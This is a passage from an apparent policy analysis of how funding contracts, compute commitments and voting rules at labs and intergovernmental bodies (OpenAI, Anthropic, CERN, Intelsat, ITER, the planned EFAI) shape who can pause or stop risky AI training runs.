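| Milestone that a safety hold suspends | $50 million | 2.5% |

A laboratory that put the chance at 10% would wait under the first contract and release under the second. The sponsor may not have wanted this, and may have picked 30 June because its accounts close then.

The third contract moves the deadline back by one day for each day of a safety hold. The laboratory still earns the $400 million, so the delay again costs $50 million, plus about $7 million in interest if the payment arrives two months late and the annual rate is 10%. A laboratory running behind schedule could abuse this term by calling its delay a safety hold. The sponsor could reasonably require a guardian body or outside reviewer to confirm the hold, and could cap the total extension at, say, 180 days. The cap would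 bring back the deadline pressure for very long holds, but most sponsors would probably refuse an unlimited extension.

### Musk's withdrawal from OpenAI

Elon Musk's quarrel with his OpenAI co-founders is the best-documented case of a funder threatening to leave an AI laboratory. Their emails later became exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*. By 2017 the founders had concluded that their nonprofit would eventually need billions of dollars a year, and they discussed creating a for-profit company that could sell shares.

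According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. In a September 2017 email, he proposed that the first investors, mostly himself, appoint four directors and that the other founders have three seats. He expected his control to end quickly as the board grew to 12 or more, leaving him with a third of the seats.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied on 20 September for himself and his co-founder Greg Brockman. He objected that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiations had made Sutskever and Brockman doubt him. So the founders were arguing about who would control a dangerous system years before they had one. Sutskever also asked Sam Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

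Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. OpenAI says that he withheld money during the talks and that Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries and running costs. In early 2018, Musk backed a suggestion to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which would pay for the research. The others declined, and he left the board that February.

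Musk's threat didn't win him control, partly because Hoffman's money gave the others time. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, in the deal that gave Microsoft its merger veto. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in total, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, and the founders were already looking for billions, so they would have needed a sponsor of Microsoft's size even if he had stayed. Losing him probably made the search more urgent and weakened their bargaining position.

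Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had known about the for-profit plans since at least 2017 and had registered a company for the purpose through his family office (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims.

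The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* adds that the judge had seemed reluctant to undo what the attorneys general had negotiated with OpenAI.

A sponsor that relies on going to court later faces deadlines. California allows three years for a claim that someone breached a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk testified that he had waited because he believed Altman's reassurances. If a contract had required his consent to change the nonprofit structure, and that right had survived his departure, he could have refused in 2019 without proving anything to a jury.

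### Microsoft's terms with OpenAI

Microsoft's money came with much more detailed terms, which the two companies rewrote in October 2025 and again in April 2026.

Under the older agreement, OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI. In principle, OpenAI could have cut off its largest investor by declaring success. The October 2025 agreement instead required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration. Verification would have had three main consequences:

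- OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, apart from sums it already owed.
- Microsoft's Azure cloud would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would expire in 2030 in any case.

Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that OpenAI built after reaching AGI.

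The April 2026 amendment removed most of the consequences of the panel's verdict. OpenAI now pays the revenue share, up to a cap, until 2030, whatever its technology achieves. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud. The verdict may still end Microsoft's access to the research methods, if that term survived the amendment, but much less money now depends on it.

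Separating the revenue share from the panel's verdict is probably good for safety. While the two were linked, OpenAI had a reason to claim AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to deny it, and neither incentive encourages an honest description of a powerful model. But the panel's job was to judge what a system could do, not to oversee safety, and the companies announced no power for it to delay a release or require extra safeguards.

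The October agreement also limited training. Microsoft could pursue AGI without OpenAI, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before the panel had verified AGI, its models had to stay below agreed thresholds of computing power. The companies set those thresholds well above the largest training runs of the time, so the limit seems to have protected OpenAI from competition more than it protected the public. It is still a useful precedent for a sponsor that wants to cap training through a commercial contract.

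Microsoft has lost much of its leverage as a supplier. It gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. GeekWire reports that Amazon later invested $50 billion in OpenAI and struck a $100 billion cloud deal with it. Any one supplier can now put less pressure on OpenAI, although OpenAI has committed to pay its suppliers more in total. Tom's Hardware put OpenAI's long-term infrastructure commitments at $1.15 trillion in May.

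### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic has made similar promises. Its prospectus leaves the total blank, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds up the contracts named in the prospectus and gets about $782–807 billion between 2026 and 2036. That sum mixes minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that an earlier confidential draft gave at least $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that such totals are not interchangeable, because they count different things.

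| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment rent | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
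| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only if Microsoft does the same, or for capacity it fails to deliver |

Tom's Hardware estimates that these five contracts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year.

Minimum payments are a bigger obstacle to long pauses than to short ones. If Anthropic stops a training run for two months, it owes Google and Amazon the same minimums, so the contracts do not make the pause more expensive. Anthropic runs its computing power as one shared pool and says that customers want more than it can supply, so it could use the freed computers to serve them. Withdrawing a released model is more expensive, because the revenue stops while the payments continue. A slowdown of a year or more would be harder still, since Anthropic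 has promised to buy computers that only much higher revenue can pay for.

A contract that neither side can easily cancel also protects the laboratory. Broadcom can't threaten to take back its equipment over a safety decision it dislikes, because the leases bind both parties except on default. Anthropic's position with SpaceXAI, Musk's company, is weaker. SpaceXAI develops competing models, and either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in January and March 2027. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, more than a third of the $103 billion a year. Anthropic would struggle to replace that much capacity in three months. The notice clause would also let Anthropic cut costs quickly if it decided to slow down.

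Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Amazon would invest $5 billion immediately, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and up to $20 billion more later. The later money depends on "certain commercial milestones", according to ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic*. Google agreed to invest $10 billion immediately and up to another $30 billion as Anthropic met performance milestones, which neither company explained.

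董 reports in *史上最赚钱的投资之一！谷歌对Anthropic持股价值已飙升至1240亿美元* that Bloomberg described Google's milestones as operational and financial targets for the years to 2030. By the end of June, Google's remaining commitment had fallen from $30 billion to $20 billion, so Anthropic had probably met at least one target.

If the remaining targets concern revenue, a long safety hold could cost Anthropic a payment, as in the illustrative example. None of the published descriptions mentions a clause that would suspend the targets. But Anthropic can afford to miss a payment. thezvi calculates from the prospectus that it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It then closed its public offering on 20 November, after the banks had taken up extra shares (Anthropic, 2026). The offering sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The founders sold a small part of these, and most of the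 $93.5 billion went to the company. Losing $20 billion would hurt Anthropic but wouldn't close it, whereas a missed payment could close a start-up with six months' cash.

### Evidence that money has affected safety

Microsoft's 2019 veto over OpenAI's mergers is the clearest documented case of a financing term conflicting with a safety commitment, OpenAI's promise to help a rival that was close to AGI. OpenAI never reached the point of acting on that promise, so nobody knows whether Microsoft would have used the veto.

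The public record contains no comparable case at Anthropic, but the company's draft prospectus, as described by CNA, warns of the possibility. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors, and the draft says their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with Anthropic's. It also warns that the business could be harmed if a supplier curtailed or repriced its computing power. This is evidence that a supplier could apply pressure, but not that one has, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

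Rosenbacke and colleagues go further, arguing that capital has already bet on speed and "will not let the companies slow down". They infer this from the size of the commitments, and recent events count against the strongest version of the claim. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, despite owing its suppliers more than a trillion dollars. Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public in April, the month it agreed the milestone payments with Amazon and Google. It cited cybersecurity risks and gave access to about 40 large technology firms, according to Mint's *$40 Billion from Google. $25 Billion from Amazon* (2026).

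These cases suggest that well-funded laboratories can hold back one model for a while. They provide much less evidence about a general slowdown, which no leading laboratory has tried. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central plan is to use its models to build better ones, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Shareholders who bought on that basis would presumably object more strongly to a year's pause than to a delayed release.

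Financial pressure is also hard to see from outside. A chief executive may never propose a delay that they know would forfeit a payment, even if no sponsor intervenes. The board would learn more if every safety paper it received listed the payments that depended on the decision.

### Protecting a safety budget

Safety researchers compete for computing time with the teams that build and sell models. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

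In May 2024, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Leike resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved the team. The *New Yorker* investigation into Altman later reported, citing people who had worked on or closely with the team, that the team received 1–2% of the company's computing power, much of it on old chips.

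The promise could be read to allow the team much less than 20% of the computing time OpenAI used in a year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing time by July 2023. It then owed the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly. If the company used 250 units in the first year, the team's 5 units would be only 2% of that. On this narrow reading, 1–2% might be close to what OpenAI had promised for the year, though few people who read "20%" would have expected it. The repeated refusals are stronger evidence of a broken promise, because the team asked for time it could use and did not get it.

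A sponsor that wants to protect safety research should therefore set the amount of computing power more carefully. A fixed number of chip-hours becomes a smaller share of the total as the laboratory grows, while a percentage provides fewer hours if the laboratory shrinks. The contract could require whichever is larger and specify current chips. It should also count the hours that researchers use for safety work, and define that work. Otherwise the laboratory could meet the target by relabelling work it would have done anyway, such as making its chatbot more polite.

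The researchers also need priority in the queue. Suppose they have 1,000 chips, but other teams can take them at busy times, which fill 70% of the week. The researchers then get the equivalent of 300 chips running all week, in periods that may be too short for a long experiment. A reserved block that nobody can interrupt would be more useful to them than a larger share of the leftover time.

Someone must have the authority to cut the computing allocation. If the chief executive can do so alone, they will probably cut it at the first urgent product launch. Requiring a guardian body's consent would protect the allocation much better. The chief executive could still borrow the chips in an emergency, provided the laboratory told the guardian body at once and returned the computing time within the next quarter.

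A fixed allocation may exceed what a small team can use, and chips don't help if the laboratory lacks good researchers or good ideas. The team could lend out unused time and keep the right to take it back at short notice. Even a modest share would be a lot of money at a large laboratory. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so a tenth would be about $590 million. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its computing power between these uses, so outsiders can't tell how much safety research gets.

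### Joint control of training runs

The contracts described so far depend on people keeping their promises or on a court enforcing them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more physical control, in which several parties jointly decide whether a risky training run can go ahead. Computing power suits this better than data or algorithms do. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect, and the amount of computing they do can be measured. Their owners can also deny people access to them, which is much harder to do with an algorithm once someone has a copy.

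One way to build such a switch would be to give a cryptographic key to each of five parties, which might be the laboratory, its cloud supplier, a guardian body, an independent evaluator and a government agency. The data centre's software would accept a training run above a set size only if enough of them signed a permit. The permit would cover a stated amount of computing and then expire, so the laboratory would need a new one to extend the run. If the keys worked as intended, no single party could start the run by ignoring the others, as Microsoft reportedly ignored the joint safety board when it tested a model in India.

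Sastry and colleagues raise the objection that joint control can end in deadlock, with the parties blocking useful training runs as well as dangerous ones. How serious this is depends mostly on how many parties must approve a run. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of vetoes, that each party independently refuses 70% of unsafe proposals and 10% of safe ones.

| Keys needed (illustrative) | Safe runs that start | Unsafe runs that start |
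|---|---|---|
| All five | 59.0% | 0.2% |
| Any four | 91.9% | 3.1% |
| Any three | 99.1% | 16.3% |

Requiring all five key holders to approve a run blocks about two in five safe runs. Requiring only four lets most of those runs go ahead, but also lets through about 3% of unsafe ones. If the key holders judge independently, four looks like the better choice for all but the most dangerous runs. It also prevents a cloud supplier from holding up a run by itself to get a better price.

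Deadlock during a run needs a separate rule. If the key holders can't agree whether to renew a permit, the safest default is to save the model's current state and pause. The laboratory could resume from the same point, so a mistaken pause would waste time and computer rent without losing the work already done. As with other vetoes, the contract should send disputes to a referee, in this case within days.

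Joint control of computing power would also miss some dangers. Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power a given capability needs, and that some narrow models could be dangerous without large training runs. A laboratory might also split one big run into several small ones or move to computers outside the scheme. Sastry and colleagues would limit such controls to industrial-scale computing and to risks that justify acting in advance, and would review the thresholds periodically. They offer joint control as one possible mechanism, and disagree among themselves about which of the mechanisms they list would be desirable.

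A laboratory could try a simpler version before an industry-wide scheme existed. It could give its guardian body one of two keys to its largest cluster and agree that no run above a set size would start without both. The guardian body would need someone who understood the proposed runs, and the laboratory would have to trust it to answer quickly. But the guardian body could then refuse a run directly, without first replacing the directors.

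## Laboratories shared by several governments

Governments that set up a laboratory together can choose almost any voting rule. They have to agree on how many votes each state gets and how many a decision needs. Those two numbers largely determine which states can start a risky project and which can stop one.

### Three voting rules

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had 25 member states in 2025, each with one vote on its governing Council. Members contribute roughly in line with national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has the same vote as Slovenia. Under CERN's convention, two-thirds of all members must agree to appoint or dismiss the director-general, and two-thirds of those voting must approve the budget. Most other decisions need a simple majority. If all 25 vote, nine states can block funding for a project, even if they would have paid for very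 little of it.

The large contributors have more power than their votes give them. In June 1994, 17 of CERN's 19 members at the time voted to build the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), its biggest machine. Germany and the UK held out until France and Switzerland, which host CERN, agreed to pay more, and the Council approved the LHC that December. The other members could have outvoted Germany and the UK, but they would have struggled to build the collider without their money. Chris Llewellyn Smith, who was director-general during the dispute, described it in *How the LHC came to be* (2007).

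The LHC also raised a safety question before it started up in 2008, because some people feared that it might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. A group of physicists, mostly from CERN, concluded that there was no danger, largely because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. Outside scientists who advise the Council reviewed the work and agreed. A woman asked Germany's Constitutional Court to make the German government act against the experiments, but the court turned her down in 2010. Although the physicists were almost certainly right, the member states depended on CERN's own staff for most of the analysis. An AI laboratory wouldn't have billions of years of reassuring evidence, so its members would have more need for their own evaluators.

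Intelsat weighted its votes. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Members invested in the network and paid to use it, and their votes depended on how much they used it. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with 60.1% of the votes, because the founders estimated usage from international telephone traffic. New members could dilute the founders' votes by up to 17%, but the American share could not fall below 50.5%. (Diluting 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, so the starting share was probably nearer the 61% that other histories give.)

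The United States could therefore block anything. To pass fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members holding 12.5% of the total vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some European votes were necessary. But if the members had not agreed after 60 days, this requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for two months, but they could not stop it if Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States.

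Intelsat's founding agreements appointed its first manager without a vote. They gave the job to COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the agreements existed, so the project's most important technical choice was already under way when the other members joined. Forethought reports that most Intelsat votes were unanimous. The members may have agreed about most things, or the smaller ones may have seen little point in casting votes they would lose.

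The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for quick agreements on favourable terms. The new agreements took effect in 1973, nine years after the first ones. They capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. A promise like this is valuable to the weaker members if the important decisions come late. The delay was acceptable for satellites, but an AI laboratory could train many generations of models in nine years.

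ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has seven members: the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Under the ITER Agreement of 2006, all seven must agree on the biggest decisions, such as the choice of director-general and the total budget. Any member can therefore block the appointment of a director it distrusts, but it needs the other six to agree before it can replace one who is already serving. Because every member can veto a change, unanimity is useful for stopping a dangerous project before it begins but much less useful once it is under way.

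France's nuclear regulator had no vote in ITER, but it could halt work there because the ITER agreement obliges the project to follow French nuclear safety law. In early 2022 the regulator refused to let ITER start joining the sections of the reactor vessel until it had better evidence, including on radiation shielding. ITER had to show that this step was safe before going ahead, even though seven governments wanted the reactor finished.

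| | CERN | Intelsat in 1964 | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | One per state | Weighted by usage | Unanimity on the biggest decisions |
| Who appoints the head | Two-thirds of all members | Founding agreements named COMSAT as manager | All seven members |
| Who approves the budget | Two-thirds of members voting | The US plus 12.5% of votes, or plus 8.5% after 60 days | All seven members, for the total |
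| Who can stop a project | More than a third of members voting, by refusing the money | The US alone, or most of the other votes together | Any member before approval; the French regulator on safety grounds |

### How much power a vote gives

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. In a hypothetical laboratory, four states hold 52%, 20%, 15% and 13% of the votes. If a decision needs a simple majority, the first state can make it alone, and the other three cannot change the result.

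Under a two-thirds rule, the first state can still block any proposal, because the others have only 48% of the votes between them. But to pass one, it now needs the support of either the second state, which brings the total to 72%, or the third, which brings it to 67%. The fourth state would bring it only to 65%, so its vote never changes a result, although it has nearly as many votes as the third.

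The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures each state's voting power. It is calculated by listing every group of states that could pass a decision and counting how often each state is critical, meaning that the group would lose the vote without that state.

| Winning group (illustrative, two-thirds rule) | Votes | Critical states |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 72% | First, second |
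| First and third | 67% | First, third |
| First, second and third | 87% | First |
| First, second and fourth | 85% | First, second |
| First, third and fourth | 80% | First, third |
| All four | 100% | First |

The first state is critical six times, the second and third twice each, and the fourth never. Dividing by the total of ten gives shares of 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%. Other rules give the same four states very different shares.

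| Illustrative rule | First (52%) | Second (20%) | Third (15%) | Fourth (13%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-thirds | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Three-quarters | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Unanimity | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Small changes in the votes can matter too. Suppose the third state gives up one percentage point to the fourth, so that each has 14%. Neither can now give the first state a two-thirds majority on its own, since 52 + 14 = 66. Under the two-thirds rule, the index becomes 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. The third state has lost half its power by giving up one-fifteenth of its votes, and the second has gained power with the same votes as before. A government negotiating its share should run this calculation before it signs, and again whenever someone proposes to admit a new member.

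The index treats every group of states as equally likely, which is rarely true of governments. If the second and third states always vote together, they can block any decision under the two-thirds rule, because the first and fourth hold only 65% of the vote. The index also leaves out everything a state controls outside the vote, such as the building that houses the computers.

The wording of the question put to a vote may matter more for safety than the voting shares. If a training run needs two-thirds approval to begin, the second and third states can block it together. But if a two-thirds vote is needed to stop a run already under way, the first state can keep it going even when all the others want it stopped. A supermajority rule protects whichever option is the default, so members who want it to protect against dangerous runs should require a fresh vote at fixed points for a run to continue,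 as with expiring permits under joint control of computing power.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The seven states that founded EFAI, listed in the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), have not yet published their voting rule. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the laboratory as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers, and gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations.

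The founders want research that is too large for a university team and too far from a product for most investors. According to Libnanews, the main subjects are new learning methods, simulation, tools for scientific research and models of the physical world, which might predict how a scene changes when someone pushes an object. Better learning methods could make many other systems more capable, even though these plans look less alarming than a race to build the most capable general-purpose agent. The laboratory's leaders, who have not yet been appointed, will set the first programmes.

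The Élysée puts the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. The private partners have pledged over €800 million in money, computing time and engineering help. According to Libnanews, the launch statement does not include a breakdown by company or the amount of cash the laboratory will receive. If the two totals are comparable, the private partners will supply up to about four-fifths of the initial resources.

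The states are considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. That equals about 11,400 processors running day and night. The hours would be less useful for large training runs if they were spread across many sites, because such runs need thousands of processors working together. The founders have not said which sites will supply the hours or how much each state will give. The choice of sites could affect safety as well as research, since a government that hosts the only suitable machine could probably stop a large run by refusing access.

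An advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first scientific directions and the rules for sharing out public computing time. Its members include Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network and the physicist Marylou Gabrié. Super Express' *Polska rusza do wyścigu o sztuczną inteligencję. Powstanie europejskie super laboratorium* also lists Piotr Sankowski, director of the Polish research institute IDEAS, as a member. The members serve in a personal capacity, so they don't have to follow a government's instructions.

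Helping to choose the first director could be the committee's most important contribution to safety, because the director will choose the projects and teams. But "help choose" could mean anything from writing the shortlist to commenting on a candidate the governments have already agreed on. Some committee members also run or work at institutes that may want the computing time, so they should probably stay out of decisions on their own institutes' applications.

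### What EU law gives the states and the Commission

The states plan to own the laboratory through a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form that the EU created in 2022 for projects shared by several countries. The founding decision, published on EUR-Lex, requires at least three member states. An assembly of members has full decision-making power, adopts the budget and appoints the consortium's director. Only states that contribute money or something else of value can be members and vote, but others may join as observers.

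The consortium's statutes must set how many votes each state has, because the decision does not. The founders could copy CERN and give each state one vote, weight the votes by contribution, or require unanimity. With one vote each and a two-thirds rule, five of the seven founders would have to agree, so any three could block a proposal. If votes followed contributions, France or Germany might be able to block one alone.

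Companies and countries outside the EU can also join a consortium if its statutes allow it. The EU member states must then together hold a majority of the votes, however much the others contribute. This prevents AMD and other private partners from taking control by outspending the governments, but they could still get a veto. If the statutes gave private members 40% of the votes and required a two-thirds majority for major decisions, the states could not make any of those decisions without private support. The founders have not said that any company will join the consortium, but private partners that provide most of the resources are likely to ask for something in return.

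The Commission takes part in the assembly's discussions but has no vote. It can veto only assembly decisions about actions financed by EU programmes that it manages centrally. If such a programme paid for a robotics project and national money paid for a large language model, the Commission could block an assembly decision on the robotics project but not one on the language model. It is less clear whether the veto would apply if the two projects shared a training run.

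Where the Commission has a veto, it can block only the assembly's decisions, so it cannot use the veto to stop a training run that the laboratory's staff start without the assembly discussing it. The Commission has stronger powers as a regulator under the EU's AI Act, which lets it require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that is on the market and poses a serious risk. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so these powers would not normally cover a training run inside the laboratory.

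The Commission can also object when the members change their statutes. It has 60 days to object to most amendments, which cannot take effect during that time unless it waives the wait. But the Commission must explain how the amendment fails to meet the requirements of the 2022 decision, which cover matters such as membership, liability and voting. If the states deleted a clause that required safety tests, the Commission would struggle to find grounds to object. A state that cares about such a clause should insist on a veto over any change that would weaken it.

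New members can also weaken a safeguard. Other EU states can join a consortium at any time on fair and reasonable terms. If five joined EFAI's consortium, and each of the twelve members had one vote, a two-thirds rule would require eight votes to pass a decision and five to block it. Three cautious founders, who could have stopped a project before the enlargement, would no longer have enough votes. The statutes could avoid this by letting any three states block a decision on safety grounds, whatever the size of the membership.

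A consortium must publish its assembly's decisions within 15 days, so the public would soon learn if the assembly ordered a pause. By contrast, OpenAI's committee has never said which releases it delayed. The publication rule would not automatically cover decisions made inside the laboratory, which will be a separate company.

### Who could stop a run at EFAI?

That separation makes the assembly's control indirect. If the states became worried about a training run, they would first have to agree on a position in the assembly. The consortium, as shareholder of the non-profit company, could then press the company's board, or replace the board if the company's articles allowed. As with Anthropic's trust, acting through the directors is a slow way to stop a run that has already started.

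The consortium could act faster by controlling the computers. It is to pool the states' computing capacity, so its agreement with the laboratory could let it suspend a run on these public machines within hours. A run on AMD's or Schwarz Digits' computers would continue unless those companies' contracts contained the same term.

The assembly could also end the whole project, though few safety problems would justify it. EUR-Lex's *Essential elements of the statutes of DC-EDIC* describes the procedure at an existing Paris-based consortium for shared digital resources. Its assembly decides on winding up and must notify the Commission within ten days. Closing an AI laboratory's consortium would not make a dangerous model safer, and it would be difficult to settle who kept the models.

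EFAI has no statutes yet, so none give anyone a safety right. The founders may have agreed some terms privately, but published accounts of the launch leave at least these questions open:

- Who must approve a large training run, and does anyone outside the laboratory have to consent?
- Who can order an immediate pause, and how long does it last?
- Who can dismiss the laboratory's director or its head of safety?
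- Who hears about a containment failure, and how soon?
- Who can keep a model secret when the laboratory is otherwise committed to open science?
- Can a state or company that withdraws take its computing time, staff or copies of the models with it?

The question of secrecy may be the hardest to settle later. CERN's convention requires it to publish its results, which suits particle physics. An AI laboratory with the same rule would have no clear right to withhold a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers. EFAI's founders also hope that some results will lead to new companies, so a request for secrecy could come from someone protecting a product. Letting an independent reviewer withhold results, on safety grounds only, would make the laboratory less likely to release dangerous work or to keep results secret for commercial reasons.

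Some people worry more that European projects will move too slowly. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, considered a similar plan by France, Germany and the Commission in *Frontier AI initiative*. CFG wanted a mixture of technical and political people on the governing bodies and advised against deciding by consensus, citing earlier European ventures as warnings. Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026) reported that a project with nearly the same name still had no agreed funding, location or leadership in February 2026. That project may have been EFAI's predecessor, though the founders have not publicly confirmed this.

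CFG is probably right about ordinary decisions. If all seven governments had to approve every research grant, good researchers would go elsewhere. But the laboratory could let the director approve routine projects alone and require the approval of five of the seven states for training runs above a set size. Any two states could pause a run for 14 days, and resuming it would again take five votes. Three states could then stop a run they thought dangerous, but two objecting to a harmless run could only delay it. The rule would need to limit repeated pauses so that two states couldn't delay a run indefinitely.

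CFG also points out that non-profit laboratories have a safety advantage because they face less commercial and geopolitical pressure to release models quickly. EFAI's owners would not lose large sums if it held back a model for six months. They might still be impatient, because ministers like to announce results before elections, and a project that promised independence from American technology would look bad if it published nothing.

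### Designs for an international AGI project

EFAI is a research laboratory with fairly modest aims, but other proposals concern a project to build AGI itself. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests Intelsat as a model for such a project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a private company with shareholders around the world in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development, and the safeguards it describes include a safety board.

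These designs differ most in who could overrule a decision to stop. The table applies Intelsat's original voting rules to training runs, treating a run like a satellite launch.

| Design | Who can stop a training run | Who can override the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The US, or other members that withhold enough votes | Nobody can override the US; it can override most groups of allies after 60 days |
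| Open global investment | The company, or the host government | Shareholders may replace the company's board; only the host state's courts or legislature can reverse its government |
| Safety board | The board | The government in charge, unless a law protects the board |

#### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought argues that sharing an AGI project would give the United States better access to its allies' researchers and resources, more influence over how AI develops elsewhere, and more legitimacy. The allies would get the technology and some say over its use. The American government had similar reasons for sharing a satellite network in the 1960s, though it could have built one by itself. It wanted developing countries to join a Western system, and an obviously American one would have been less attractive to them.

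The report recommends the general approach of weighted votes, with supermajorities for important decisions, because at Intelsat this gave the United States control and its allies meaningful influence. It leaves the membership and vote shares to future work, and it does not claim that a multilateral AGI project is a good idea overall or that Intelsat is a better model than CERN.

Under the 1964 numbers, the allies would have little power to stop a run. At first, they could block one if members with more than 27.4% of all votes refused, leaving the other allies with less than the required 12.5%. After 60 days, they would need more than 31.4%. Europe had almost exactly that share, so even a united Europe would need Canada, Japan or Australia to join it. Making a block harder to maintain over time makes sense when delay is the main danger, but for an AI model, the 60 days might end just as the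 evaluators discovered what was wrong. The project could keep the 60-day rule for contracts and budgets but remove it for training runs and releases.

The most serious objection is that a powerful state may refuse to share AGI at all. Satellites had military uses, but armed forces could set up their own systems, and a shared telephone network did not threaten anyone's army. AGI could be decisive in a war. A government that believed this would want to keep it from its partners and would hardly let them veto its development.

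Forethought accepts that the military stakes are higher, but replies that the United States also depends more on its allies than it did for satellites. In the 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. Allies would have more to offer this time. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Netherlands and are mostly made in Taiwan.

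This reply is fairly persuasive about the founding negotiations, when the allies could refuse to cooperate without a better share of the votes, but less so once the project is running. Cutting off new chip-making machines might slow the project in a year or two, but it would not stop a model already training on existing chips. The allies should therefore use their bargaining power to secure a right of approval at the start, while the United States still needs their signatures.

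#### Open global investment

Bostrom's model would change much less. One or more private companies would build AGI, and investors anywhere, including foreign governments and pension funds, could buy shares. Each company's host government would regulate it, and international agreements could protect the foreign owners. Bostrom does not present this as ideal, but part of its appeal is that companies, shares and regulators already exist, which would matter a lot if AGI arrived before governments could negotiate a treaty.

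The company could stop a training run for any reason, and the host government could stop it by law, so neither could force a dangerous run through if the other refused, at least in normal times. In an emergency, the government might take over the company and remove one of the two checks.

Foreign investors would get a share of the profits but very little control over safety. If the company were worth $1 trillion, a government that spent $30 billion would own 3% of it. The government might make a great deal of money, but it could not stop a training run with 3% of the votes. Anthropic already resembles this model in some respects, since foreigners can buy its shares but its founders hold most of the votes on general matters.

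Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government not to interfere. If it came to see AGI as vital to its security, it could seize the company, cancel foreign shares or ban the export of the company's models. A treaty might discourage this, but the government would be most tempted to act when the shares were most valuable.

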